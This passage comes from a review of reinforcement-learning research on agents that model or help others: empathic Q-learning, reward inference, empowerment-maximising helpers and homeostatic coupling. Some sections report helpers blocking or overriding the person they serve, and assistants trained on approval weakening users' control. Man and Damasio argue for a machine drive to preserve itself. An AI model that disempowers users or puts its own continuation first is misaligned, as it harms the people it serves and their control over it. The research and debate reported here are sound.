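If Q_emp for moving above the cat were 7, training would lower it towards 6.35. Suppose that backing away leads to a state worth 8 from either position, so that y is 8.2 and y_emp is 7.7. A selfish robot moves above the cat (9.1 against 8.2), while the empathetic robot backs away (7.7 against 6.35). With these numbers, the empathetic robot would also move above the cat if β rose above 0.8.

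Bussmann and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld, a simple simulation on a grid of squares, much like this example. The cat wandered at random, and the robot earned a reward of 1 for every step it stayed operative, up to 500 steps. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but survived less well at first and took longer to learn. This makes sense because the cat was the only danger in the room, and harming it removed that danger. The less selfish robots eventually learned to survive without harming the cat.

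Their other gridworld had a robot, a human who moved at random and nine batteries. Each agent's first battery was worth 1.0, its second 0.9, its third 0.8 and so on. A robot that took all nine would collect 5.4 and leave the human nothing, while a split of five and four would be worth 4.0 and 3.4, or 7.4 in total. Less selfish robots took fewer batteries. The rewards were most equal at β = 0.5, and at β = 0.25 the robot got fewer batteries than the human.

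Both experiments relied a good deal on the designers, who told the robot where the other agent was, even when it was out of view, and wrote the routine that swapped the two agents' positions. Empathic DQN does apply values the robot learned about itself to another agent, but Bussmann and colleagues designed that transfer and chose β.

#### The person in the vat

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) exposed a less obvious weakness using a gridworld based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent earned 1 for reaching a goal, lost 0.01 per step, and earned nothing for smashing a vat to free the person inside. It could also get stuck in a vat itself and learn from experience that this was bad.

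Empathic DQN rescued the person when the vat was close to the robot's shortest route, but did poorly when a rescue required a detour. Tong and colleagues concluded that its empathy was not strong enough. The update target suggests a more specific explanation. While the person is in the vat, the swapped state is about equally bad wherever the robot stands, so moving towards the vat improves nothing until the robot smashes it. The target for Q_emp also uses the selfish network's estimate of future reward, so the value of a rescue never spreads back to the steps that lead to it. If this is right, increasing the weight on the person would not be enough to send the robot on a long detour.

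Tong and colleagues include their empathy term in the reward, so ordinary learning can pass its value back to earlier steps along a route. Their agent rescued the person in at least 99.5% of episodes late in training in every layout that had someone to rescue.

They also trained an ordinary DQN with no empathy term. It freed the person 98.7% of the time when the vat blocked its shortest path, but never when the vat was off to one side. Testing it only on the first layout might well have made it seem altruistic.

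### The same method used only for prediction

Bussmann and colleagues compare their method to self-other modelling, which Raileanu, Denton and colleagues introduced a year earlier in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Self-other modelling also reuses an agent's own network to understand another agent, but it infers only that agent's goal.

The agent's network takes three inputs: the state, the agent's own goal and its current guess about the other agent's goal. To improve the guess, the agent runs the same network from the other agent's position and compares the prediction with what the other agent just did. It then adjusts the guessed goal, but not the network's weights, to make the observed action more likely.

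In one game, two agents collected coins of three colours on a grid. Each had a secret colour, and both received the same reward:

(coins of agent 1's colour)² + (coins of agent 2's colour)² − (coins of the third colour)²

Agents with self-other modelling learned to pick up more coins of their partner's colour than of the useless colour. The three baselines, which didn't explicitly estimate the partner's goal, didn't learn to tell these colours apart, although two of them correctly predicted about half of the partner's actions.

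Each agent was rewarded for collecting its partner's coins, so this seemingly considerate behaviour also increased its own reward. In another game, two agents needed some of the same scarce ingredients, and only one of them could complete its recipe. Agents with self-other modelling used their guesses about the other agent's goal to beat the baselines, winning about 75–80% of games. They inferred goals the same way in both games, and only the rewards determined whether they helped or competed.

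### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Empathic DQN assumes that the other agent values what the learner values. Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, considered this its key limitation and used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour.

Inferring an agent's reward is difficult because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. An agent that walks from A to B may be seeking B or avoiding A. *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* makes the more general point that neither an agent's reward function nor its degree of rationality can be determined from its behaviour alone, or even from its full algorithm. According to the essay, humans can still judge one another's motives because the mental processes they use to do so are similar from person to person.

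In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) add other agents' expected returns to the learner's reward. According to Senadeera and colleagues, this approach assumes that the learner already has a list of the others' possible reward functions and the probability of each.

#### The Sympathy agent

Senadeera and colleagues' own agent watches another agent that follows a fixed policy. It first trains a network to give the highest value in each state to the action that the other agent took, and treats these values as the other's Q-function. It then rearranges the usual equation for Q-values to recover the rewards:

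R_other(s, a) = Q_other(s, a) − γ max Q_other(s′, a′)

After rescaling the inferred rewards, the learner trains on the mixture

β × own reward + (1 − β) × inferred reward of the other

Here the learner adjusts β, its degree of selfishness, using a formula written by its designers. β rises when an action leads to a state that is much better for the other agent than for the learner, and falls when the reverse is true. This is meant to stop the learner from sacrificing itself to a predator that would benefit greatly from eating it. In a small version of Pacman, where the learner was Pacman and the other agent was a ghost, β averaged 0.27 when Pacman harmed the ghost and 0.86 when the ghost killed Pacman.

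After eating a power pellet, Pacman could earn 50 points by harming the ghost. The Sympathy agent harmed the ghost less often than a selfish Pacman did, and also won more often. Senadeera and colleagues suspect that always avoiding the ghost is easier to learn, which would mean the game was not a hard test of concern for the ghost.

In the door games, the learner could open a door for the other agent, losing one point and getting no reward from the environment. When the other agent was locked in, the Sympathy agent inferred that opening the door was worth +10.8 to the other agent, and opened it. In another layout, the door hid just one of the other agent's pellets, and the inferred value was −2.3 when it should have been positive. The benefit came later, when the other agent reached the pellet, and the method failed to trace it back to the door. The Sympathy agent still opened the door sometimes,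 because it had correctly inferred that the other agent got reward from its pellets.

#### EMOTE

In *Empathetic Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), a summary of her doctoral research, Senadeera described the next step as having an agent project the other agent's state onto itself and observe its own response. This led to *EMOTE*, which Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues presented at the IJCAI conference in 2024. They illustrate the idea with someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice. This person may not relate to a friend's enjoyment of liquorice, but can understand it by picturing the friend eating chocolate.

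EMOTE makes this substitution with a neural network, the Imagination Network. It takes the state that the other agent sees, s_i, and changes it into an "empathetic state", s_e. The learner then applies its own Q-function to s_e. Training minimises

(1 − δ) × action error + δ × |s_i − s_e|

The action error is large when the learner's Q-values in s_e favour a different action from the one the other agent took in s_i. The other term penalises changes to the state, and δ sets the balance between the two. The network is therefore trained to make a small change to the scene that would lead the learner to act as the other agent did. If the other agent goes left for a red pellet and the learner prefers green ones, turning the red pellet green would make the learner go left too. The learner then treats its own Q-values in the altered scene as the other agent's Q-values in the real one, and recovers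 the rewards as the Sympathy agent does.

The inferred rewards have to fit values the learner already has, which narrows down the possible reward functions and puts the rewards on roughly the learner's own scale. Researchers can also look at s_e to see what the network substituted for what.

Senadeera and colleagues replaced the Sympathy agent's original inference method with EMOTE. They tested one version that altered the scene feature by feature and another that altered it all at once. For comparison, they hand-wrote a rule that swapped the agents' pellet colours and hid a button that only the learner could use. The button opened a door in the assistive games and let the learner harm the other agent in the adversarial ones. The table gives the rate for each outcome.

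| Game and outcome | Selfish | Sympathy agent | EMOTE, by feature | EMOTE, whole scene | Hand-written swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive 1: door opened | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Assistive 2: door opened | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial 1: other agent harmed | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Adversarial 1: learner won | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
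| Adversarial 2: other agent harmed | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial 2: learner won | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Many of these figures have margins of error of 0.10 to 0.15, so small differences mean little. EMOTE's clearest gains over the original Sympathy agent were in Assistive 2, where it opened the door about twice as often, and in Adversarial 1, where it harmed the other agent about half as often. In Adversarial 2, every considerate agent won far less often than the selfish one.

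In Assistive 2, EMOTE also opened the door about twice as often as the hand-written rule, which is odd because the rule's inferred rewards were closer to what one would expect. In its empathetic states, EMOTE sometimes turned the button into one of the learner's own pellets. The button was in front of the door, and the other agent headed for the door much as the learner headed for food. EMOTE may therefore have helped partly because it wrongly treated the button as rewarding to the other agent.

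In a separate game with three agents, a selfish learner ate an average of 2.38 pellets belonging to one of the other agents and 1.66 belonging to the other. The whole-scene version of EMOTE reduced these averages to 1.75 and 1.08, the same as a hand-written swap did. Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, reached 1.90 and 1.26 with a similar win rate, so EMOTE's advantage in considerate behaviour was small here, although its inferred rewards were more consistent.

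### Finding the other agent in the first place

In all the experiments since 2013, the designers specified which part of the environment was the other agent. A robot in a real kitchen would have to infer for itself which things have goals, distinguishing a cat from a moving curtain, for example.

Potapov and Rodionov suggested comparing explanations by length. A model with a second agent takes more information to write down, but if there is a second agent, what happens can be described more briefly with it. In their simulations, the two-agent description became shorter after enough steps. They did not attempt the harder task of searching for the right model, and they left open what should count as an agent.

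Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, have made a start on that job. Their system assumes that agents work roughly as it does. It begins with the networks of an agent trained on one game, then watches a different game without labels for who is acting or what they are doing. It predicts each next state by supposing that an agent is choosing among the possible actions:

P(next state) = Σ P(action) × P(next state | action)

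Training improves these predictions while keeping the networks close to those of the original agent. If something in the scene is pursuing a goal, the system should be able to predict its behavior by adjusting what it assumes the agent values.

In the experiment, the original agent had learned to collect food on a 15 × 15 grid. The system then watched another agent that had learned to reach the lower-left edge, alongside a decoy that moved at random. To test what it had inferred, the system had to perform the watched agent's task itself. After 35 episodes, it did far better than random movement and approached the watched agent's score. Kuhn and colleagues infer that it had learned to tell the agent from the decoy.

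The researchers hope that such a system would eventually tend to care for other agents, because it would combine its own policy with theirs into a joint policy. This is still future work, and they call the present task "purely epistemic". They have yet to test the system with several real agents, a partial view of the world, or agents that work very differently from it. They also haven't specified how it would combine the two policies, so the current design gives no weight to the other agent.

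### When the other agent likes what the learner dislikes

Suppose the food on the holder's side of the mesh is a bitter fruit. Eating it is worth −1 to the holder and +1 to its partner. A holder that estimates its partner's reward by imagining itself in the partner's place will wrongly estimate −1 and withhold the fruit. The more weight it gives to its partner's reward, the more strongly it will prefer to withhold the fruit, and this preference is strongest in a completely selfless holder.

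Bussmann and colleagues recognised this problem. Two people may disagree about whether a food is disgusting or delicious, and a robot may earn reward for plugging itself into a wall, which would not benefit a cat. They suggested that agents should project only some kinds of reward, such as those for physical harm, and that the other agent should be able to signal when the learner is wrong. They also mentioned a "silver rule" that counts only negative rewards, but this would not help with the fruit, since the holder's dislike of it is a negative reward and would still be counted.

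Projection can work well when agents want the same things. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) had each agent learn a model of its own reward and use it to estimate the others' rewards from what happened to them. In their main experiments, every agent had the same reward function. The games included Clean Up, in which agents must leave their apples to clean a river or no more will grow, and Escape Room, in which some agents must pull a lever at a loss to themselves so that others can leave. In both, the best agents using projection did as well as agents that could see the others' true rewards. But projection gives the wrong estimate for the bitter fruit because, as Mohamed and colleagues point out, when reward functions differ it estimates the reward the learner would have received in the other's place.

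Methods that infer reward from behaviour have a better chance of getting it right. If a partner keeps reaching for the bitter fruit, the Sympathy agent has evidence that the partner likes it. EMOTE could treat the bitter fruit as the learner's own favourite sweet fruit, and so get both the sign and the approximate size of the reward right, but only if the learner has a comparable favourite. Senadeera and colleagues acknowledge that the method struggles when the other agent has richer goals than the learner or entirely different ones, for example when the learner collects objects and the other agent explores.

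Inferring rewards from behaviour also fails in some cases that projection handles well. The person in Tong and colleagues' vat never moved, so a robot could not infer from their behaviour that they wanted to get out. A robot that had itself been stuck in a vat could still work out that this was bad. Projection seems most useful for recognising things that harm nearly everyone, and behaviour for learning about tastes and projects. Bussmann and colleagues sensibly suggest combining the two, so that a robot first projects its own rewards onto an unfamiliar kind of agent and then corrects them by inverse reinforcement learning. Other researchers avoid the problem by building agents that help without inferring goals.

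Even a perfect estimate of another agent's reward doesn't determine how to act on it. Bussmann and colleagues call understanding another's situation "empathy" and deciding how, or whether, to act on that understanding "ethics". A holder that knows its partner loves the bitter fruit might hand it over, sell it or throw it away out of spite, depending on the designer's choice of w. With several partners, the designer must also decide whether the holder should consider their average welfare or that of the worst-off.

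One version of Mohamed and colleagues' agents is rewarded when the others do well. Another is also penalized for being behind, which can give it a reason to fire a beam at agents that take more than it does. Both versions can use the same estimates of how the others are doing, so a more accurate estimate could make an agent better at helping the others or better at choosing which ones to fire at.

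## Agents that help by keeping another's options open

A person can hold a door for a stranger without knowing where the stranger is going. Some researchers have built artificial helpers on the same principle. These helpers try to keep as many future states as possible within another agent's reach, instead of inferring what that agent wants.

Agents with very different goals tend to seek resources, safety and freedom of movement, because these are useful for almost any goal. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) cites a proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, in environments with certain symmetries, an action that leads to more possible states is more likely to be the best one for an agent whose goals are unknown. Safety researchers worry about machines that gather options for themselves, but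 the paper uses the same reasoning to propose machines that give options to others. This should usually help, although it might not in any particular case.

### Measuring options

The oldest measure is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. They treated the world as a communication channel, in which an agent sends a message by acting and receives it as a later state. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

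E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is a sequence of n actions starting in state s, and S′ is the resulting state. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the result. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could randomise its actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it does. It is zero if every sequence leads to the same state. In a world without chance, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach with n actions.

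Finding this maximum is slow, and to do it for someone else a helper needs to know their possible actions and have a simulator to try them in. Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a helper that could learn by watching. They defined three simpler measures of the choice available to the agent being helped, which they call the leader:

- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can reach in n steps.
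- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, −Σ p(s′) log p(s′), which gives less credit for states the leader seldom reaches.
- Immediate choice is the same entropy only one step ahead. If every action leads to a different state, it equals the entropy of the leader's next action, so the helper can compute it from the leader's policy alone.

A corridor has five squares, numbered 1 to 5. The leader is on square 2, and square 3 is a doorway. At each step the leader tries to go left, go right or stay, each with equal probability, and stays put if a wall or a shut door blocks it. The first three rows of the table use a horizon of three steps.

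| Measure | Door shut | Door open |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete choice | 2 squares | 5 squares |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 2.32 bits |
| Entropic choice | 1.00 bit | 2.06 bits |
| Immediate choice | 0.92 bits | 1.58 bits |

With the door open, entropic choice is lower than empowerment because this aimless leader reaches square 5 only once in 27 tries. A helper maximising any of the four measures would open the door.

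Small changes to the example can remove the incentive. If the leader were on square 1, a helper that looked one step ahead would count two squares whether the door was open or shut. If the helper computed immediate choice from the leader's actions alone, it would get 1.58 bits in both cases, because the leader pushes against a shut door as often as it walks through an open one.

### Game companions and human pilots

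Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, used empowerment to control a computer character that accompanies the player through a dungeon. At each turn, the companion chooses the action with the highest expected value of

0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.2 × companion's own empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment

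Transfer empowerment is the companion's influence on what the player will perceive, and it keeps the companion close enough to be useful. A companion that maximised only its own empowerment would wait in the middle of a room, because it has few possible moves in a corridor. When transfer empowerment was included, the companion followed the player through the corridor.

The companion shot an enemy that was aiming at the player, even when the enemy was no threat to the companion. When enemies threatened both of them and the player could survive a hit, the companion saved itself first and then rescued the player. When the next hit would kill the player, it sacrificed itself. The designers scripted none of this, but they did have to make two changes. Game characters usually move as well with one health point as with ten, so an injury didn't reduce the player's empowerment, and the companion ignored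 it unless it could foresee the player's death. The designers therefore made injured characters' actions more likely to fail. The companion also fled from the player because the player could shoot it, so the designers made it disregard that possibility. They tested the companion in only a few purpose-built scenes without human players, which show what the method can do but not how reliably it works.

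Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested the idea with people in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*. They trained a helper on a general task reward plus a weighted measure of the human's empowerment. In a preliminary simulation, four heavy blocks surrounded a simulated human at the centre of a grid, and the helper could move the blocks but could not see the human's goal. A rival helper that inferred the goal from two candidates succeeded every time if the true goal was one of them. Its success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the list, and to 50% when the list contained every square. It failed by moving a block onto the true goal. The human then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the helper no further evidence. With the empowerment helper, the human always reached the goal but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 with the rival in its best case.

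In the main study, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a difficult game about using thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot that didn't know where the flags were could override the player's controls. Computing empowerment would have been too slow, so Du and colleagues simulated ten random flights from each state and gave the copilot a bonus based on the variance in where they ended. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus. The better copilot slowed and steadied the craft, which made it easier to steer. But when the researchers weighted the bonus too heavily, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a hovering craft can still move in many directions after a landed one has stopped.

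### Helping a leader without knowing its goal

Franzmeyer and colleagues dropped the task reward and trained the helper mainly to maximize the discounted sum of the leader's choice over time. In their grid experiments, they first trained a leader to fetch an apple, then fixed its policy and trained the helper. In the door scenario, the leader could reach the apple only while the helper stood on a distant switch. The helper learned to stand there, letting the leader get the apple, when the horizon was long and the discount factor high, but not when the horizon was short and the discount factor low. The researchers also tried Du and colleagues' method with every horizon from 1 to 12, and the helper opened the door only with horizons of 2 to 5.

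In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader earned 94.3% of the normalised reward with a cooperative partner and 4.0% with one that moved at random. Its immediate choice was 55.3% of the maximum with the cooperative partner and 19.1% with the random one. The researchers then trained a new partner to maximise the leader's immediate choice, with no reward for apples. With this partner, the leader eventually earned about as much as with a supervised partner, which received the leader's own reward, and far more than with a random partner or one trained to explore widely.

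The unsupervised helpers did even better in a game of tag, where three helpers could block three pursuers chasing the leader. The pursuers caught the leader less often when the helpers maximised its immediate choice than when supervised helpers received its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect this is because the leader's choice changes at every step, while the supervised helpers had little to learn from until a pursuer caught the leader. If so, the unsupervised helpers did better because their goal was easier to learn, and supervised helpers might catch up with more training.

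Maximising other agents' choice also worked in a task with no map. A helper handed out three kinds of resource to two consumers, each of which wanted only two kinds. The consumers failed to get what they wanted in 34% of attempts when the helper acted at random, 8.1% when it knew their rewards, and between 7.1% and 8.2% when it maximised one of the choice measures. The differences among the trained helpers were much smaller than the variation between runs.

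These are strong results for a helper that knows nothing about the leader's goals, but in the foraging and tag experiments, the researchers calculated immediate choice directly from the leader's policy. A helper in the real world would have to estimate that policy by watching the leader.

### The blocked corridor

In another grid scenario, the door was always open and the apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor. The leader could fetch it without help, so the helper only had to keep out of the way. With a short horizon and a high discount factor, the helper instead stayed at the entrance to the corridor, and the leader never reached its apple.

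The helper was maximising its objective correctly. A leader has fewer moves in a narrow corridor, where it can only go forwards, go back or stay, than in the open. The helper's short horizon limited its count to the squares near the leader, and its high discount factor gave weight to the leader's choice at later steps. It therefore kept the leader out of a place with few immediate options.

A long horizon solved the problem: with twelve steps, the helper moved away. Twelve steps were enough to reach any square on the grid, so entering the corridor no longer reduced the leader's options much, while blocking it put some squares out of reach. With Du and colleagues' method, the helper blocked the corridor at every horizon above 2, so a horizon of 2 was the only setting that passed both this test and the door test.

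Franzmeyer and colleagues regard the failure as avoidable with the right settings, which is true in this grid. But they could recognise those settings because they knew where the apple was, and the method is meant for cases in which nobody knows the leader's goal. The longer horizon also worked because the leader could walk back out of the corridor, whereas many human goals involve giving up options permanently. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a couple who have a child and can no longer go on holiday wherever they like. An assistant that maximised the couple's options might try to stop them from having the child, and a longer horizon would not necessarily prevent this.

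The helper also failed to use good evidence about the leader's goal. The leader had learned to head for the apple, and the helper used that behaviour only to predict where the leader might go, not to infer where it was trying to go. A helper that inferred goals would have had a reason to move aside.

Immediate choice is highest when the leader is equally likely to take any action next, so a leader with a clear goal scores low. This causes no trouble in tag, where a leader with only one sensible move is probably about to be caught. But a leader walking straight towards its favourite apple is just as predictable, and a helper could raise the leader's score by making it hesitate.

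### Which options matter

One response is to consider only the influence a person actually exerts. Myers and colleagues train an assistant to maximise *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between the human's current action and later states, given how the human really behaves. A neural network estimates it by learning to predict which future states follow from which actions. In simulated kitchens from the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, this assistant beat one that inferred the human's reward. The gap was largest in a cramped kitchen, where the simulated human scored 91 with this assistant, 69 with one that acted at random, 39 with the reward-inferring one and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. None of these experiments involved real people.

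Myers and colleagues also proved that the human's average reward is at least proportional to the square root of effective empowerment, assuming that the assistant looks far ahead, every state is reachable, and the human's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The last assumption is hard to meet, since people care whether a room is clean but not where each speck of dust is.

Without that assumption, maximising empowerment can be useless to the person. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a robot that can give someone one of two sets of controls for three steps. One is a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment.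 The other lets the person reach any one of four goals, but allows only 13 histories (one for each goal at each of three possible times, plus one for reaching none), or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment chooses the switches, so the person can't reach any of the four goals.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply this result to the whole line of work from Du to Myers. Effective empowerment might avoid the problem in this example, because someone who ignored the switches would exert no influence through them, but it would still have trouble with scrambled controls. If a robot swapped the keys on someone's keyboard, each key would still have a distinct effect, so the information passing from keys to screen could stay the same while the person typed nonsense.

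Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count attainable goals instead of distinguishable states. For each goal g that a person might have, they estimate C(g), the discounted probability that the person would reach it by trying. The person's power is then

log₂ Σ C(g)²

Someone who can certainly reach either of two goals has 1 bit of power. Someone with a 50% chance at each of four goals has none, because the squares of the four probabilities add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Switches that serve no goal add nothing. However, the designer has to supply a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising such a measure can exploit how the list was chosen.

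Training an assistant on user approval has faults, as empowerment does. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with AI assistants and found that users gave higher approval ratings to the conversations with more potential to disempower them. An assistant trained on approval could therefore learn to weaken its users' control over their own decisions. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies empowerment to coding assistants, which learn without human feedback to write code that helps a programmer finish more tasks more quickly. In tests where another language model played the programmer, the method increased the share of problems solved on the first attempt.

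### Bystanders

All these helpers serve one person, and the options they create for that person may reduce other people's options. For example, an assistant that keeps a manager's calendar flexible by reserving every meeting room leaves the rest of the office without one.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put an assistant, a user and a bystander in small grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained one kind of assistant to maximise the user's effective empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often these assistants left the bystander with less effective empowerment than a randomly acting assistant did, in 100 random layouts for each set of abilities.

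| What the assistant could do | Maximising user's empowerment | Inferring user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The researchers counted any reduction as disempowerment, so these figures measure how common the harm was but not how serious. For example, some assistants stayed on the bystander's goal, while others left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

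The two objectives differed most when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze it to remove that noise. The empowerment assistant already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to intervene. It was less harmful here, even though neither objective gave the bystander any weight.

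In a preliminary experiment, Yang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. The researchers weighted the two people equally, but point out that there is no correct answer to how much each should count.

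A simple sum also allows a large gain for one person to make up for another's loss. Heitzig and Potham limit this by combining people's individual powers, I, as

−log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where a higher ξ gives more priority to the people with least power. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined score of 1, while a pair with 1 and 3 bits scores only 0.68, although the total is the same. If two people have 1 bit each and one of them loses it, no gain to the other can compensate. This is still a theoretical proposal, and the designer has to choose how strongly to favour the weak.

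### Does such a helper care?

Franzmeyer and colleagues call their helpers altruistic. The word is defensible, because the helper pursues almost nothing but the leader's choice and its help doesn't depend on a favour in return. Under the definition of concern for others used here, the main doubt is what the helper is concerned for. *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (2024) contrasts altruism in the usual sense, which aims at others' well-being, with maximising the number of states another agent can reach. At the entrance to the corridor, the helper consistently pursued the leader's options and made the leader worse off.

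The designers wrote whatever concern these agents have for others into the objective. The specific behaviour emerged from that objective, since nobody told the helper to stand on a switch or the companion to shoot the player's attacker. Christoph Salge, who worked on the game companion, says in *Games that auto create content including non player character behaviour*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research-results service, "We gave our companion three motivations." Designers can just as easily give agents the opposite motivations. *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018) uses the same approach to produce enemies that try to reduce the player's empowerment while increasing their own.

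Most of these helpers also had very little to lose. An agent that has no use for apples sacrifices nothing by standing on a switch. The game companion did have something to lose, because its own empowerment counted in its decisions and would fall to zero if it died. It gave that up for the player, but under weights that its designers had chosen by experiment. Guckelsberger and colleagues note that the companion would not "care" about the player at all if the player's weight were set to zero.

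## Tying a partner's bodily need to the agent's own

Most of the helpers described so far had no needs of their own. Other researchers give each agent a simulated body that it must keep alive, then connect its needs to a partner's so that the partner's hunger counts as part of the agent's own. Yoshida and Man call this connection homeostatic coupling.

### Hunger as a source of reward

Homeostasis is the way a living body keeps internal conditions, such as temperature or blood sugar, within a range compatible with life. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin based a theory of reward on it in 2011. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, each internal variable has a *set point*, which is its ideal value. The *drive*, D, grows as the body moves away from the set point, and the agent's reward is the reduction in drive from one step to the next:

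r = β (D now − D next)

The constant β scales the reward. Suppose the set point is an energy level of 0, the drive is the square of the energy level, β is 100 and a piece of food adds 0.1. For a very hungry agent at −0.5, eating reduces the drive from 0.25 to 0.16, which gives a reward of 9. For an agent at −0.1, the same food gives a reward of 1. For an agent already at its set point, the reward is −1, because eating takes the agent past it. The value of food depends on the state of the body, so the designer doesn't have to set it.

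An agent might seem able to cheat by starving itself and then enjoying a large meal. But it loses reward as its drive rises, and the meal only wins that reward back. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

return = β [D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)]

D₀ is the drive at the start, which the agent can't change, so the best it can do is keep its future drive low.

### The case for a vulnerable machine

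Man and Damasio (2019) argued in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* that an intelligent machine should have an overriding goal of its own, self-preservation, as living things do. A process like homeostasis might then motivate the machine and let it evaluate its behaviour, much as feelings do in animals. They hoped that such a machine would care about what it does.

Both later worked with Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues on *Preventing Antisocial Robots* (2023), which extended the argument to empathy. They argued that existing work promotes sociopathic behaviour because it concentrates on inferring people's feelings or performing a suitable response. They concluded that an AI must be vulnerable and fully empathic to be safe for people.

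*Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, a University of Southern California article by Crable, compares AI to human sociopaths, who can learn how to react to other people's emotions, though this does little to stop them from doing harm. Sociopaths at least fear what might happen to themselves, while a machine lacks even that restraint. Antonio Damasio told Crable that an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". In his scheme, for which he has a US patent, internal variables represent the machine's health. Undesired actions upset their balance and good actions restore it.

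Someone still has to decide which actions are undesired. If the designers decide, the machine's "health" is a way of delivering their rewards and penalties, and having a body doesn't explain why the machine would value people.

A more common worry is that a drive to survive would make a machine dangerous. The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019) raises this objection and quotes Man and Damasio's answer, which rests on two rules for robots, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". Only the second rule protects people, so if it failed, the robot would look after itself and nobody else.

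A machine that can feel bad might also suffer. The 2023 article *Artificial consciousness* describes a proposal to suspend research on artificial consciousness until 2050 for this reason. It also discusses the idea that a conscious machine could limit its suffering through something like Buddhist meditative states. That might be kinder to the machine, but if it could detach itself from its own distress, it could perhaps also detach itself from distress about others.

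The claim that vulnerability is *necessary* also looks too strong if the aim is helpful behaviour. Franzmeyer's helpers stood on switches and blocked pursuers without bodily needs. A body might still be necessary for affective empathy, which by definition involves a change in one's own state. It is easier to test whether a body is *sufficient* for helping, and Yoshida and Man did so.

### Four versions of the holder

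Yoshida and Man gave every agent a body to maintain, and varied what the holder could observe and whether its partner's drive counted.

| Condition | Holder observes partner's energy | Partner's drive counts |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Affective | No | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes |

In the affective and full conditions, the holder's drive was

D = D(holder) + 0.5 × D(partner)

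In the food-sharing task, each agent's energy was either High or Low. At each step, a High agent had a 10% chance of becoming Low. Once Low, it stayed Low until it got food. The agent that held the food, called the holder, could eat it or pass it. The episode ended early if either agent stayed Low for ten steps in a row. The researchers trained 20 holders in each condition.

Holders in the "none" and "cognitive" conditions rarely passed food, and their episodes stayed short. Those in the "affective" and "full" conditions kept both agents alive for much longer. Holders in the "full" condition passed food mainly when their partner needed it. Those in the "affective" condition couldn't detect when their partner needed food, so they passed it often and gave too much.

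"Affective" is a slightly misleading name for this condition. A person who catches another's distress notices feeling worse, but the holder observed only its own energy, which its partner's hunger did not change. The hunger affected the holder only through its training rewards, from which it learned that passing food was often rewarded.

The second task took place in a corridor of five squares, with food at the right-hand end and a partner confined to the left. The holder had to pick up the food, carry it to the partner and hand it over. Energy now fell by 0.003 per step, a piece of food restored 0.1, and the episode ended if either agent's energy fell below −1 or rose above 1. Again, only the coupled holders learned to feed their partner.

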